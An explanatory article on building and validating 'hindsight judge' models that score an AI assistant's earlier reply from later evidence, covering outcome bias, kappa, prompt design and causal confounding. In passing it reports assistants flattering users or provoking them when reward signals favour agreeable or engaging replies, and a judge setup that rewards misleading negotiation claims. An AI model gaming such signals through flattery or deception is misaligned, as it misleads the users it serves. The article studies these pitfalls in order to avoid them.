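# Judging an Earlier AI Reply by What Happened Later: How Hindsight Judge Models Are Built, Validated and Used

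## What a hindsight judge is and what it can be asked to measure

A hindsight judge is a language model that scores an earlier reply from an AI assistant after reading what came next, which may be the user's following messages, the result of a tool the assistant called, or a report of how things turned out. People can read only a small fraction of assistants' conversations, and some faults show up only later, when the user tries the advice. A model that reads past the reply can catch such faults, but it can also give a reply a lower score because of events the reply didn't cause.

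### Judges and reward models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text and produces new text in response to the text it receives. Developers build chat assistants from such models and also use them to grade. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM-as-a-judge as any use of a language model to assess an object, an action or a decision by standards set beforehand. The evaluator gives the model the item and some context, usually a written instruction and sometimes the earlier dialogue. The model's output is the verdict, which may be a number on a scale, a yes or no, a preference between two replies, or a choice from a list.

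A reward model does a related job during training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe how this usually works. Developers train a model, which the paper calls a preference model, on human feedback to predict which replies people prefer. They then use its output as the reward signal while fine-tuning the assistant, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. Gu and colleagues count serving as a reward model among the roles a judge can play. A hindsight judge can serve in this role or only grade replies. Grading alone leaves the assistant unchanged, whereas training can build a reward model's mistakes into it.

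### The same judge with and without the later evidence

The target message, y, is the assistant message the judge scores. The prior context, x, is everything in the conversation before that message, and the later evidence, o, is everything the judge receives that came after it. A prefix-only judge is given only x and y, and its score is s(x, y). A hindsight judge is also given o, and its score is s(x, y, o).

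The prefix-only score s(x, y) does not depend on anything that happens after the reply. Two conversations that are identical through the target message get the same score, apart from randomness in the model's output, even if one ended in thanks and the other in a lost job. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state the general limit that no judge, however capable, can extract a distinction that its input lacks. In their example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not answer the question. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, one of which quoted a price per square foot, it flagged the answer. The missing material in that case came before the answer, but the same limit applies to material that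 comes after it.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) applies a similar distinction to forecasting. A judge that reviews the information the forecaster already had can pass on its own biases, while checking what later happened brings in new evidence. Forecasts are well suited to being judged by outcomes because they predict those outcomes. Advice is harder to judge this way because what happens to the user depends on much besides the advice.

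*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of score with the same judge. Its evidence comes from agents doing household tasks step by step in a text simulation, not from chat, so y is an action such as opening a microwave. In one episode the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The judge, a commercial model named JEV, rated from 0 to 1 whether each action had helped. Given only the steps up to that point, it scored opening the microwave 0.20 and the premature trip to the cabinet 0.79. Given the whole episode, it raised the first score to 0.76 and lowered the second to 0.60. Both changes were in a sensible direction, though 0.60 is still high for a step that the agent had to undo.

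### The missed interview

In an invented example, a user asks which train to catch for an interview, and the assistant recommends the 9:10. That evening the user writes, "I missed the interview."

In version A, the 9:10 is scheduled to run that day and would have arrived in good time, but the railway cancels it because of a storm that nobody had forecast when the user asked. In version B, the published timetable shows that the 9:10 does not run that day. Only version B reveals a fault in the reply. The storm in version A is an unrelated later event, meaning something that happens after the target message and changes the reaction or the outcome, but that the message did not cause.

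The prior context, the target message and the complaint are the same in both versions. If the later evidence o contains only the complaint, the judge's input is identical, and even a better model would have no basis for scoring the versions differently. The versions differ in why the user missed the train, so someone has to add evidence of the reason to o, such as a cancellation notice, a page of the timetable or a second message in which the user explains.

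The fault in version B was also there when the assistant sent the message, so a prefix-only judge with a timetable could have found it without waiting for the evening. The complaint adds a reason to look at the timetable, which matters when there are a million replies and nobody knows which ones to check.

### Three quantities that one score can mix

An instruction such as "rate this reply in light of what happened" does not specify what the rating should measure, and there are at least three possibilities.

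- **Decision quality** is how good the reply was given what the assistant knew or could have found out at the time.
- **The reaction** is what the user says or does next, such as thanks, a correction or the same question again.
- **The outcome** is what happened when someone acted on the reply, whether or not the user liked it.

Decision quality is fine in version A and bad in version B, and the other two are bad in both. Decision quality depends partly on what the assistant could have found out. An assistant that could have looked up the timetable but didn't gave a poor answer. An assistant that couldn't look anything up could still have told the user to check, so a flat "take the 9:10" was a poor answer from that one too.

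The quality of a reply, its outcome and the user's reaction can differ in other ways too. Suppose that in version B the railway puts on an extra train at 9:10 because of a football match. The user arrives early, gets the job and writes back delighted, but the recommendation was just as careless as before. In another case, the assistant tells a user that a weak cover letter is superb. The user is pleased, but the advice was bad and so was its result, because the employer never replies. In a third case, the assistant points out that a passport will expire too soon for a planned trip. The user is annoyed, but renews it and travels without trouble. The reply and its outcome were both good, despite the user's negative reaction.

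User ratings also show that reactions can differ from outcomes. Sharma and colleagues studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They flagged conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline when the transcript showed signs that users had acted against their own values, often expressing regret. It was above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed. These ratings cannot grade any single message, because they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But they show that user satisfaction is weak evidence of a good outcome. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes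 on his blog, OpenAI similarly says of its own ratings that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can favour the more agreeable reply.

People distinguished the quality of a decision from its outcome long before language models. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote an earlier writer's remark that a decision is a bet, whose merit depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the result. They sort the relevant information by who has it. Joint Information is what the judge shares with the decision maker at the time of the decision. Judge Information is what only the judge has, typically the outcome. Actor Information is what only the decision maker had. For a hindsight judge, x is mostly Joint Information and o is mostly Judge Information. Actor Information would be anything in the assistant's context that the saved conversation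 leaves out, such as a web page it had opened.

They argue that Judge Information does not directly affect how good the decision was, but can be indirect evidence about it. A bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision if the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. If the judge already has all the relevant information, the result adds no evidence, and letting it change the rating is outcome bias, which means rating the same decision differently because it happened to turn out well or badly.

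This scheme does not quite cover assistants. In version B, the assistant never looked up the timetable, which is the decisive fact, and the judge may not have it either. The omission still counts against the reply because the assistant could have checked. Later evidence can therefore properly lower a score for decision quality in two ways, by giving clues about what the assistant knew or by showing what it should have checked, but the storm does neither and so should not lower the score.

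### The validation question

Later evidence is useful because some faults show only once somebody uses the reply. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), for example, the fault in a spreadsheet macro surfaced when the user ran it and lost data. A prefix-only judge, which doesn't see what happened after the reply, may pass such a reply as competent.

A difference between the hindsight score and the prefix-only score shows only that o had some effect. Validation must also test whether the score changed for the right reason, which depends on which of the three quantities the score is meant to measure. Suppose the judge is meant to grade decision quality, and o includes the cause of the missed train. Then s(x, y, o) should stay close to s(x, y) in version A and fall in version B. If it falls by the same amount in both, the judge is responding to the missed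 interview and fails as a grader of replies. The same judge would be working correctly if it were meant to measure whether the user got to the interview.

### Agreement, kappa, precision and recall

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, which come from experts, users, or a checkable fact such as the timetable. Four measures are common in these tests.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's label matches the reference label. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for matches expected by chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the reference each assigned "faulty" and "sound" at random, at their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues define recall as the share of real defects that the judge finds. Precision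 is the share of the judge's complaints that identify a real defect.

The train case shows how these behave, using invented numbers. An assistant recommends a train 1,000 times. Fifty of the recommendations name a train that does not run, and all fifty users miss their appointments and complain. The other 950 recommendations are sound, but forty of those users also miss their appointments and complain, because of storms and broken alarm clocks. We can use these cases to compare a judge that never finds a fault with a judge that blames the reply whenever the user complains.

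| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds a fault | 95% | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Blames the reply for every complaint | 96% | 0.69 | 56% | 100% |

Agreement hardly distinguishes the two judges, because sound replies are so common that a judge can score 95% by approving everything. Kappa does distinguish them. The second judge's kappa is 0.69, which counts as "substantial" by one common rule of thumb. That label is partly justified, because a complaint raises the chance that the reply was faulty from 5% to 56%.

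Yet this second judge's labels do not depend on why anyone missed a train. On the ninety conversations that contain a complaint, it labels every reply faulty and is right about fifty of them, so its kappa is exactly 0. It cannot tell version A from version B. On a random sample of conversations, most of them without any complaint, its score would still look respectable. The 56% precision is the only number in its row that suggests a problem, and it does not show whether the forty false alarms are scattered errors or, as here, every user who had bad luck.

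## Building the judge: what it sees, what it is asked, what it may answer

A judge can tell bad luck from a bad recommendation only if it is given enough information to distinguish them and is asked to do so. Whoever builds the judge has to decide which message to score, how much of what followed to show, what to ask, which answers to accept, and what to do when repeated runs disagree.

### Which message to score

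Most conversations contain several assistant messages, and a complaint at the end could be about any of them, so the judge must be told which one to evaluate. Liu and colleagues number the steps of an episode and send a separate request for each action, telling the judge to evaluate only the action at that position. Scoring every action in a training run this way cost them only 22 to 30 US dollars.

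*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scores all of one speaker's messages in a single request. The conversations are role-plays between two language models, each with a private goal, such as getting a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the finished dialogue and rates how much each message contributed to the speaker's goal. A single request costs less than a separate one for each message, but it makes the ratings depend on each other, because the instructions tell the judge to avoid giving the highest score to more than one message unless they are equally critical. This works for dividing up the credit for a success but less well for finding faults, since a conversation can contain two bad replies or none.

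The last message in a conversation has nothing after it for the judge to use. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on users' reactions to its own earlier moves, leaves such messages out. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tried counting the user's departure as a mark against the message. Both choices have drawbacks, because people leave when an answer is useless and also when it is complete.

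### Coarse signals from the next message

Pang and colleagues worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and the same number from its users. They labeled each bot message by applying simple rules to the user's next message, without using a language model as a judge. Under one rule, a bot message counted as good if the user replied at all. Under others, the reply had to have at least 5 or at least 20 words. Further rules required a reply of at least five words that an automatic classifier rated as positive, as either positive or neutral, or as joyful.

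They then trained a small model to predict each label from the conversation up to and including the bot's message. Its inputs were the same as a prefix-only judge's, but its training labels came from later evidence. They had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and used the model to pick the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for several kinds of behaviour. In the table, net wins are the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

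| Signal used to choose replies | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
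| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made the bot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have provoked people into answering. The 20-word rule won the most comparisons but made the bot somewhat more unfriendly. The joy rule halved the controversial replies, though Pang and colleagues add that a bot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

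Some of these differences are small. With about 200 replies per row, the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% amounts to seven replies. Only the 20-word and joy rules did significantly better than the original bot at the 5% level. All the signals increased information-seeking, but so did choosing the candidate that BlenderBot rated most probable (43%). Part of the increase therefore probably comes from choosing among 20 candidates, whichever signal is used.

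The rules also ignore most of what the user writes. For example, "Thanks so much, but the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays" is polite and long enough to pass several of them, even though it points out a mistake.

### Reading the user's reaction

Chen and colleagues used a language model to read the reaction. In their picture game, a person and a model both see ten abstract shapes, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets, the model selects or deselects shapes, and the person sees the result and continues. They win if the model selects exactly the targets before the turns run out.

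After each round of games, a "feedback decoder" labels the model's moves. The decoder is the original, untrained version of the same model, IDEFICS2-8B. It could use everything before and after a move, but Chen and colleagues found that it needed only the previous move, the user's response to it, the target move and the user's next message. More history seemed to distract it.

The prompt contains only text, so the decoder has no access to the shapes and cannot check whether a move was right. The decoder classifies the feedback in the user's last message, and its answer becomes the label for the move just before that message. The prompt lists typical signs, such as "no" and "undo" for negative feedback, and "good" or moving on to the next stage for positive. In the two-way version, the decoder must answer positive or negative, with an instruction to lean towards negative when a message sounds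 neutral. The three-way version also allows neutral as an answer.

To check the decoder, crowdworkers read about 1,000 turns from each round and judged whether the user seemed satisfied. More than 90% of the decoder's positive labels were right, if neutral turns count as correct. About 15% of its labels were false negatives, for instance when a user showed approval only by describing the next shape. These figures measure how well the decoder classifies users' reactions, not whether the model's moves were right, and crowdworkers could mark a user as satisfied even when the model had selected the wrong shapes.

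Leaning negative did little harm in this experiment because the most successful training method used only moves labeled positive. A false negative just removed one good example from the training data, while a false positive would have taught the model a mistake. The same instruction would be a poor choice for measuring how often an assistant fails, because it would inflate the failure rate.

After six rounds of play and retraining, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Chen and colleagues then redeployed the starting model alongside the final one, and the starting model won 33%, so users' practice does not explain the gain. But the game suits the method unusually well. The user knows the right answer and sees each selection at once, so the user's reaction closely matches the outcome. Someone who asks for travel or medical advice often cannot tell whether the advice is right, and the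 Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues gave good ratings to conversations that had left them with a false belief.

### How much later evidence to show

A user may write "perfect, thanks" before trying the advice, so the next message can mislead the judge. Liu and colleagues tested how a judge's rankings change as it sees more of what followed, using agents doing household tasks rather than chat. The judge first saw only what came before an action, then also the immediate result, and then 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining steps. Across 167 episodes, seeing the immediate result moved an action's rank within its episode by an average of 1.95 places, and seeing the whole episode moved it by 3.30.

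A change of rank is not necessarily an improvement, but the episode with the heated mug suggests how seeing more steps can help the judge. The judge first scored the premature trip to the cabinet 0.79. It raised the score to 0.90 after seeing the immediate result, with the cold mug now in the cabinet, then lowered it to 0.52 after seeing a quarter of the remaining steps. Its score for opening the microwave went from 0.20 to 0.18 and then to 0.66. In both cases, the immediate result moved the score in the wrong direction, and a slightly longer window corrected it.

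Yu and colleagues compared labels from a judge that saw only the dialogue so far with labels from a judge that saw the whole dialogue, by training a model on each. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, which scored 6.76 out of 10 for reaching its goal in 14 hard scenarios. It scored 6.69 after further training on the first kind of label and 7.81 after further training on the whole-dialogue labels.

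GPT-4o wrote these labels and also scored the results, which could favour the trained model. Four other language models also scored it above its starting point. Human raters gave it 5.89, against 5.41 for an earlier method, Sotopia-π. That gap is about half the size of the one in GPT-4o's scores (7.81 against 6.84). Neither check included the model trained on prefix-only labels.

Longer windows also let in more events unrelated to the reply. Pang and colleagues tried labelling each bot message by the number of later user messages, or by the total words in them. Their classifiers predicted these labels with less than 60% accuracy, and the team dropped both signals. How long a conversation lasts depends on many things besides one message. A judge that reads the later messages has an advantage over a count because it can pick out the one that returns to the reply's subject.

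For a long conversation, it seems sensible to show the judge everything that followed and clearly mark the reply being judged. For comparing two assistants, it is better to show a fixed number of later turns, because otherwise early messages get far more later evidence than late ones, and long conversations get more than short ones. Some evidence has to come from outside the conversation, like the timetable in the train example. Fetching it costs money, so it makes sense to do so only for replies that a complaint or a prefix-only judge has already flagged.

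### What to ask

A judge can give very different scores from the same later evidence, depending on the question it is asked. Liu and colleagues compared a "value" question (how likely is the agent to complete the task if it takes this action and then continues as before?) with a "progress" question (did the action contribute usefully towards the goal?).

The test used 462 household episodes, each with at least one milestone (an action that completes a subgoal) and at least one action that changed nothing. When the judge saw the whole episode and was asked the value question, it scored milestones only 0.05 higher than the actions that changed nothing in the same episode. When it was asked the progress question, the gap was 0.36. The first gap is small because the judge can see how the episode ended, so "will this succeed?" has the same answer at every step. Similarly, a judge asked whether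 a conversation went well would give every reply in it much the same score.

All six judge models in the study separated the two kinds of action better with the progress question. The question's wording also includes two warnings, that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress" and that later success does not justify a needless detour. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from these warnings, but they are easy to copy.

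Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their baseline was GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that end better than the group's average. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. To distinguish between actions, they took the judge's score for each action, subtracted the group's average score, and added half the difference to the action's credit. The table shows the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

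| What the judge saw and the question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far, value | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps so far, progress | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode, value | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode, progress | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Training worked best in both settings when the judge saw the whole episode and was asked the progress question. When the judge was asked the value question, showing it later evidence made the ALFWorld model worse than one trained with no judge. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved with the best combination, completing 83.8% of the household tasks, up from 77.6% with GRPO alone, and 73.6% of the shopping tasks, up from 66.1%.

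Liu and colleagues took the baseline figures from another group's paper and did not rerun that training. They tested each trained model three times, which shows how much test results vary but not how much a second training run might differ. The comparison among the four judge set-ups is more reliable because they share a training procedure.

Even the progress question does not measure decision quality. Recommending the 9:10 did not help the user reach the interview in either version of the train example, so a judge could answer "no" for both. Yu and colleagues tell their judge to ignore a message's quality and consider only how critical it was to the goal. They observe that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation, and a judge that follows these instructions should reward such a claim.

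Their label, r = G × A, also includes the outcome directly. G is the speaker's overall goal score, and A, between 0 and 1, is the judge's rating of the message's contribution. A message with A = 1 gets a label of 9 if the dialogue scores 9 out of 10, but only 2 if the other speaker refuses to compromise and the dialogue scores 2. In version A of the train example, the storm would reduce G to 0, so the recommendation's label would also be 0.

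Someone who wants to measure decision quality should therefore ask how good the message was given what the assistant knew or could have found out. Reactions and outcomes need their own questions, preferably in separate requests. Yu and colleagues already score the goal, the relationship and new knowledge in separate requests. Training on the average of the three gave the score of 7.81, compared with 7.21 for the goal alone. Adding a fourth criterion, how believable the speaker was, lowered the score to 6.30, so adding questions does not always improve the label.

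### Which answers to allow

A judge can answer with a number or a category, and there is little evidence in favor of asking for fine-grained numbers. Chen and colleagues had their decoder choose among 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but its numbers were poorly calibrated. When Yu and colleagues trained models on labels from a 3-point and a 10-point scale, the 10-point scale led to a lower goal score (6.44 against 6.74).

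A yes-or-no question can produce a graded score. For one of their judge models, Liu and colleagues took the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its first word and computed P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The judge then doesn't have to generate a numerical score itself, but the computed score still needs to be checked against reference labels.

A third category, neutral, can catch doubtful cases. The three-way decoder moved many positive reactions into it, leaving fewer but cleaner training examples. After three rounds, the model trained with two-way labels won 78.7% of its games, and the model trained with three-way labels won 74.0%. The three-way model had been slightly ahead in the first two rounds. Each figure comes from about 330 games, so the later gap could be due to chance.

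"Neutral" describes the user's tone, though, and a hindsight judge needs another answer for when the later evidence is irrelevant to the reply being judged. A furious message about a cancelled train is not neutral, yet it may have no bearing on whether the assistant's recommendation was good. None of these experiments tested such an answer, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

In the earlier example of 1,000 train recommendations, ninety users complained, and fifty of them had received a faulty recommendation. A judge that sees only the complaints and must answer "faulty" or "sound" will either mark forty sound replies as faulty or miss fifty faulty ones. If it can also answer "says nothing," the evaluator learns that the complaints don't show which replies were faulty and that the timetable needs checking for all ninety.

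Evaluators should treat this answer as missing evidence, not as a score halfway between good and bad. If no more evidence is available, they can fall back on the prefix-only score s(x, y). A judge could also give this answer on every hard case, so evaluators should report how often it appears and include test cases where the later evidence settles the question.

### Combining repeated verdicts

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an evaluator may run the judge several times and take the majority answer. If each run were wrong 20% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong 10.4% of the time. But the runs share a model, a prompt and any gaps in the input, so they can make the same errors. If the input contains only a user's complaint about missing an interview, even a hundred runs won't establish why the user missed it.

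For one-word answers, reading the probability of "Yes" gives much the same information as running the judge repeatedly, and it takes only one run. Repeated runs are more useful when the judge writes out its reasons first, because the reasons can differ from run to run.

Using several models may help more, since their errors may differ, but they can also make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between different models' labels for the same messages. When they had four people label 20 dialogues, GPT-4o's labels correlated with the people's at 0.64 to 0.77, while the people's labels correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93. So agreement among models does not guarantee that they agree with people.

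The evaluator also needs a rule for split votes. Pang and colleagues asked five crowdworkers about each pair of replies and recorded a tie when no answer had a majority. A hindsight judge could follow the same rule and return "says nothing" when no verdict gets at least three of five votes. Keeping the individual votes is also useful, because a three-to-two verdict deserves less trust than a unanimous one.

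### A complete prompt

The following prompt asks about decision quality and uses categories instead of a number.

```
Score one earlier message from an AI assistant.

PRIOR CONTEXT
{everything before the target message}

WHAT THE ASSISTANT COULD USE
{the tools and sources it had at the time}

TARGET MESSAGE
{the message and the time the assistant sent it}

LATER EVIDENCE
{numbered items, each with its source and time}

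The judge is asked what the later evidence shows about the target message, given what the assistant knew or could have found out when sending it.

RULES
- Judge only the target message, not the whole conversation.
- A complaint does not prove a fault, and thanks do not prove
  that the message was good. Look for the reason behind them.
- Do not count an event against the message if the assistant
  could not have foreseen it.
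- Do count a fact that the assistant could have looked up or
  could have told the user to check.
- If the evidence fits a faulty message and a sound message
  equally well, answer SAYS_NOTHING.

ANSWER IN THIS ORDER
Deciding item: its number, or "none"
Reason: one sentence
Verdict: FAULT, NO_FAULT or SAYS_NOTHING
```

In both versions of the train example, the user asks which train to take to an interview that day. The assistant can look up timetables, and at 7:30 it replies, "Take the 9:10." Item 1 of the later evidence is always the user's evening message, "I missed the interview." The table shows the answers a correct judge should return, not a model's output.

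| Version | Further items of later evidence | Deciding item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2: that day's timetable, in which the 9:10 arrives in good time. 3: a notice from 8:50 cancelling the train because of a storm that no earlier forecast had mentioned. | 2 | NO_FAULT |
| B | 2: that day's timetable, which has no 9:10. | 2 | FAULT |
| A or B | None | none | SAYS_NOTHING |

In version A, the timetable shows that the recommendation was right when the assistant sent it, and the 8:50 notice explains the missed interview but doesn't count against the reply. In version B, the timetable was available at 7:30, so the assistant could have avoided the mistake. If the evaluator has only the complaint, it has to get the timetable or keep the prefix-only score.

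Nobody has tested this prompt, and a judge may still mark the reply down in version A because the user missed the interview, despite the rules. Asking the judge to name the item that decided its answer makes some of these errors easier to spot. If it answers FAULT and cites item 1, it has treated the complaint as proof.

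## Separating the reply's effect from unrelated later events

An evaluator can prompt a judge model to disregard bad luck, but checking whether it does requires a definition of the reply's effect. Causal research usually defines that effect as the difference between what happened after the reply and what would have happened if the same user had received a different reply at the same point.

### The effect of a reply

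Let R(y) be the reaction or outcome that follows reply y, scored so that higher is better. The effect of sending y instead of another reply, y′, in the prior context x is

E[R(y) − R(y′) | x]

where E is the average over everything that could have happened afterwards. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of a single step by a coding agent in much the same way. Nobody can observe the difference in one conversation, because the user receives only one of the two replies. An evaluator has to estimate it from similar conversations, a rerun or a simulation.

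The answer depends on which reply is chosen as y′. In version B of the train example, recommending the 9:10 leaves the user worse off than recommending a train that runs, but no worse off than recommending another train that doesn't exist. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lists three possible comparisons for learning agents: a random action, the action a fixed reference agent would choose, and the agent's own usual behaviour. A random reply is not a useful comparison for chat. Using the assistant's usual behaviour to find faults is risky, because an assistant that routinely invents trains would score about zero for inventing another. A fixed reference, such as a reply that an expert has checked, avoids this problem.

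The averaging matters too. Suppose that in version A an 8:40 train got through before the storm closed the line. Recommending the 8:40 would have got the user to the interview that day, but nobody could have known this at 7:30. Over all the mornings that looked the same at that time, the two recommendations would have done about equally well. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "What would have happened if" from "What would happen if". Judging decision quality means answering the second question, so a judge would be wrong to lower the score just because another reply would have turned out better that day.

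### Three ways to blame the wrong cause

A diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect makes the difficulties easier to tell apart. One arrow runs from the prior context to the reply, because the assistant bases its reply on that context. Another runs from the reply to the reaction, and this is the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

An **independent later event**, such as the storm, affects the user's reaction but is unrelated to the reply. Such events add noise to the verdicts. They are as likely to follow good replies as bad ones, so bad replies still draw more complaints on average over many conversations, but the verdict on any one reply may be wrong.

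A preference that the user hasn't yet stated can also affect their reaction to a reply, even though it couldn't have affected the reply itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used a model to judge whether each piece should apply to every user with the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions. Feedback fails this test when, for example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan.

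A **common cause** affects both the reply and the user's later reaction. Someone facing eviction may ask a question that is hard to answer well, and may be unhappy whatever the assistant writes. Weak replies and unhappy users would then occur together even if the replies made no difference. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes this problem at a text-based crisis counselling service. Counsellors may use more positive language with congenial people, who are also easier to satisfy. An analyst who saw positive language and good outcomes together might then recommend such language for people in much worse situations, where it could be out of place.

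Comparing replies to the same prior context removes much of this confounding. He and colleagues argue that an agent chooses its next step from the context it has received, plus some randomness in sampling, so hidden difficulty cannot influence the choice once that context is fixed. However, the argument requires a complete record. If the software dropped part of the context and nobody saved it, the missing part can be a common cause of the reply and the later outcome, and reweighting the saved record cannot remove its effect. The same problem arises with any Actor Information missing from a chat log, such as the assistant's standing instructions.

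**Later turns** are harder to handle because the reply helps to produce them. Suppose the assistant recommends a 9:10 train that doesn't exist, the user asks which platform it leaves from, and the assistant answers "platform 4". That evening the user complains. A judge may blame the platform answer because it is plainly false and closest to the complaint. But the user asked about the platform only because of the first mistake, so any harm the second answer caused is also an effect of the first. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer, but its method assumes that the feedback is about the most recent reply, and the paper acknowledges that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

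Later turns can also create a misleading link between their causes. A user may write "this is hopeless" because the reply was bad or because a website was down. These two causes may be unrelated across all conversations, but among the conversations that contain this message, a bad reply is less likely if the website was down. Statisticians call an event with two causes, like this message, a collider. A judge that has information about the outage is right to rate the reply higher because of it.

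### An outage in numbers

In this invented example, an assistant helps customers of a payment website, and 20% of its replies are bad. On ordinary days, complaints follow 60% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. If the website goes down after the assistant has answered, those rates rise to 75% and 40%. The table gives the expected number of complaints per 1,000 conversations.

| Conditions | Complaints after bad replies | Complaints after good replies | Share of complaints that follow a bad reply |
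|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Outage throughout | 150 | 320 | 32% |
| Outage in one conversation in five | 126 | 96 | 57% |

The replies are equally good in all three rows, but how well a complaint distinguishes bad replies from good ones varies. On an ordinary day, a bad reply is 12 times as likely as a good one to draw a complaint (60% against 5%), but during the outage it is less than twice as likely (75% against 40%).

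The 57% in the last row is correct for the batch as a whole, but the probability that a complaint indicates a bad reply is 75% on ordinary days and 32% during the outage. A judge that uses 57% for every complaint is therefore too lenient on ordinary days and too harsh during the outage. It needs data on which conversations the outage affected, since users may not mention the outage.

Suppose the company runs model P for an ordinary week and model Q for the week of the outage. Both give bad replies 20% of the time. Users complain in 16% of P's conversations and 47% of Q's, so a judge that attributes every complaint to the reply would estimate that Q gives bad replies nearly three times as often as P. Even a model that never gave a bad reply would have drawn complaints in 40% of its conversations during the outage week.

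Within each conversation the outage was an independent event, but it acts as a common cause when P and Q are compared, because the week determined both which model answered and how often users complained. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same error in comparing counsellors, because a counsellor who receives more difficult clients can look less effective than an equally good colleague. More conversations of the same kind would only make the false difference between P and Q look more certain. Running both models in the same week and assigning users to them at random would remove that difference.

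### Subtracting the part that luck explains

If the evaluator knows which conversations the outage affected, it can remove much of the outage's influence from the averages by subtraction. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the family of reward-based training methods that includes GRPO. The simplest of these methods credit an action with all the reward that follows it. Better ones first subtract a baseline, which is the reward that was expected anyway.

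The next table applies this to complaints when the outage affects one conversation in five. The third column subtracts the overall complaint rate of 22%. The last column subtracts the complaint rate under the same conditions, which is 16% without the outage and 47% with it. A positive number means more complaints than expected.

| Reply | Complaint rate | Difference from overall rate (points) | Difference from rate in same conditions (points) |
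|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no outage | 5% | −17 | −11 |
| Bad, no outage | 60% | +38 | +44 |
| Good, outage | 40% | +18 | −7 |
| Bad, outage | 75% | +53 | +28 |

With a single baseline, good replies sent before the outage look worse than average. Separate baselines correctly distinguish good replies from bad ones in both conditions, but only on average. A good reply that happens to draw a complaint during the outage still counts as 53 percentage points worse than expected, because the expected complaint rate was 47% and the complaint counts as 100%.

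Subtracting a baseline can't fix the comparison of P and Q either. Only Q answered during the outage, so the outage baseline would have to come from Q's own conversations, and Q's average score minus that baseline would always be zero.

In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used baselines like those in the last column for systems disturbed by an outside process, including queues, computer networks and simulated robots. They showed that a baseline that accounts for the disturbance adds no bias. In their experiments, it also made training more stable and improved the final behaviour.

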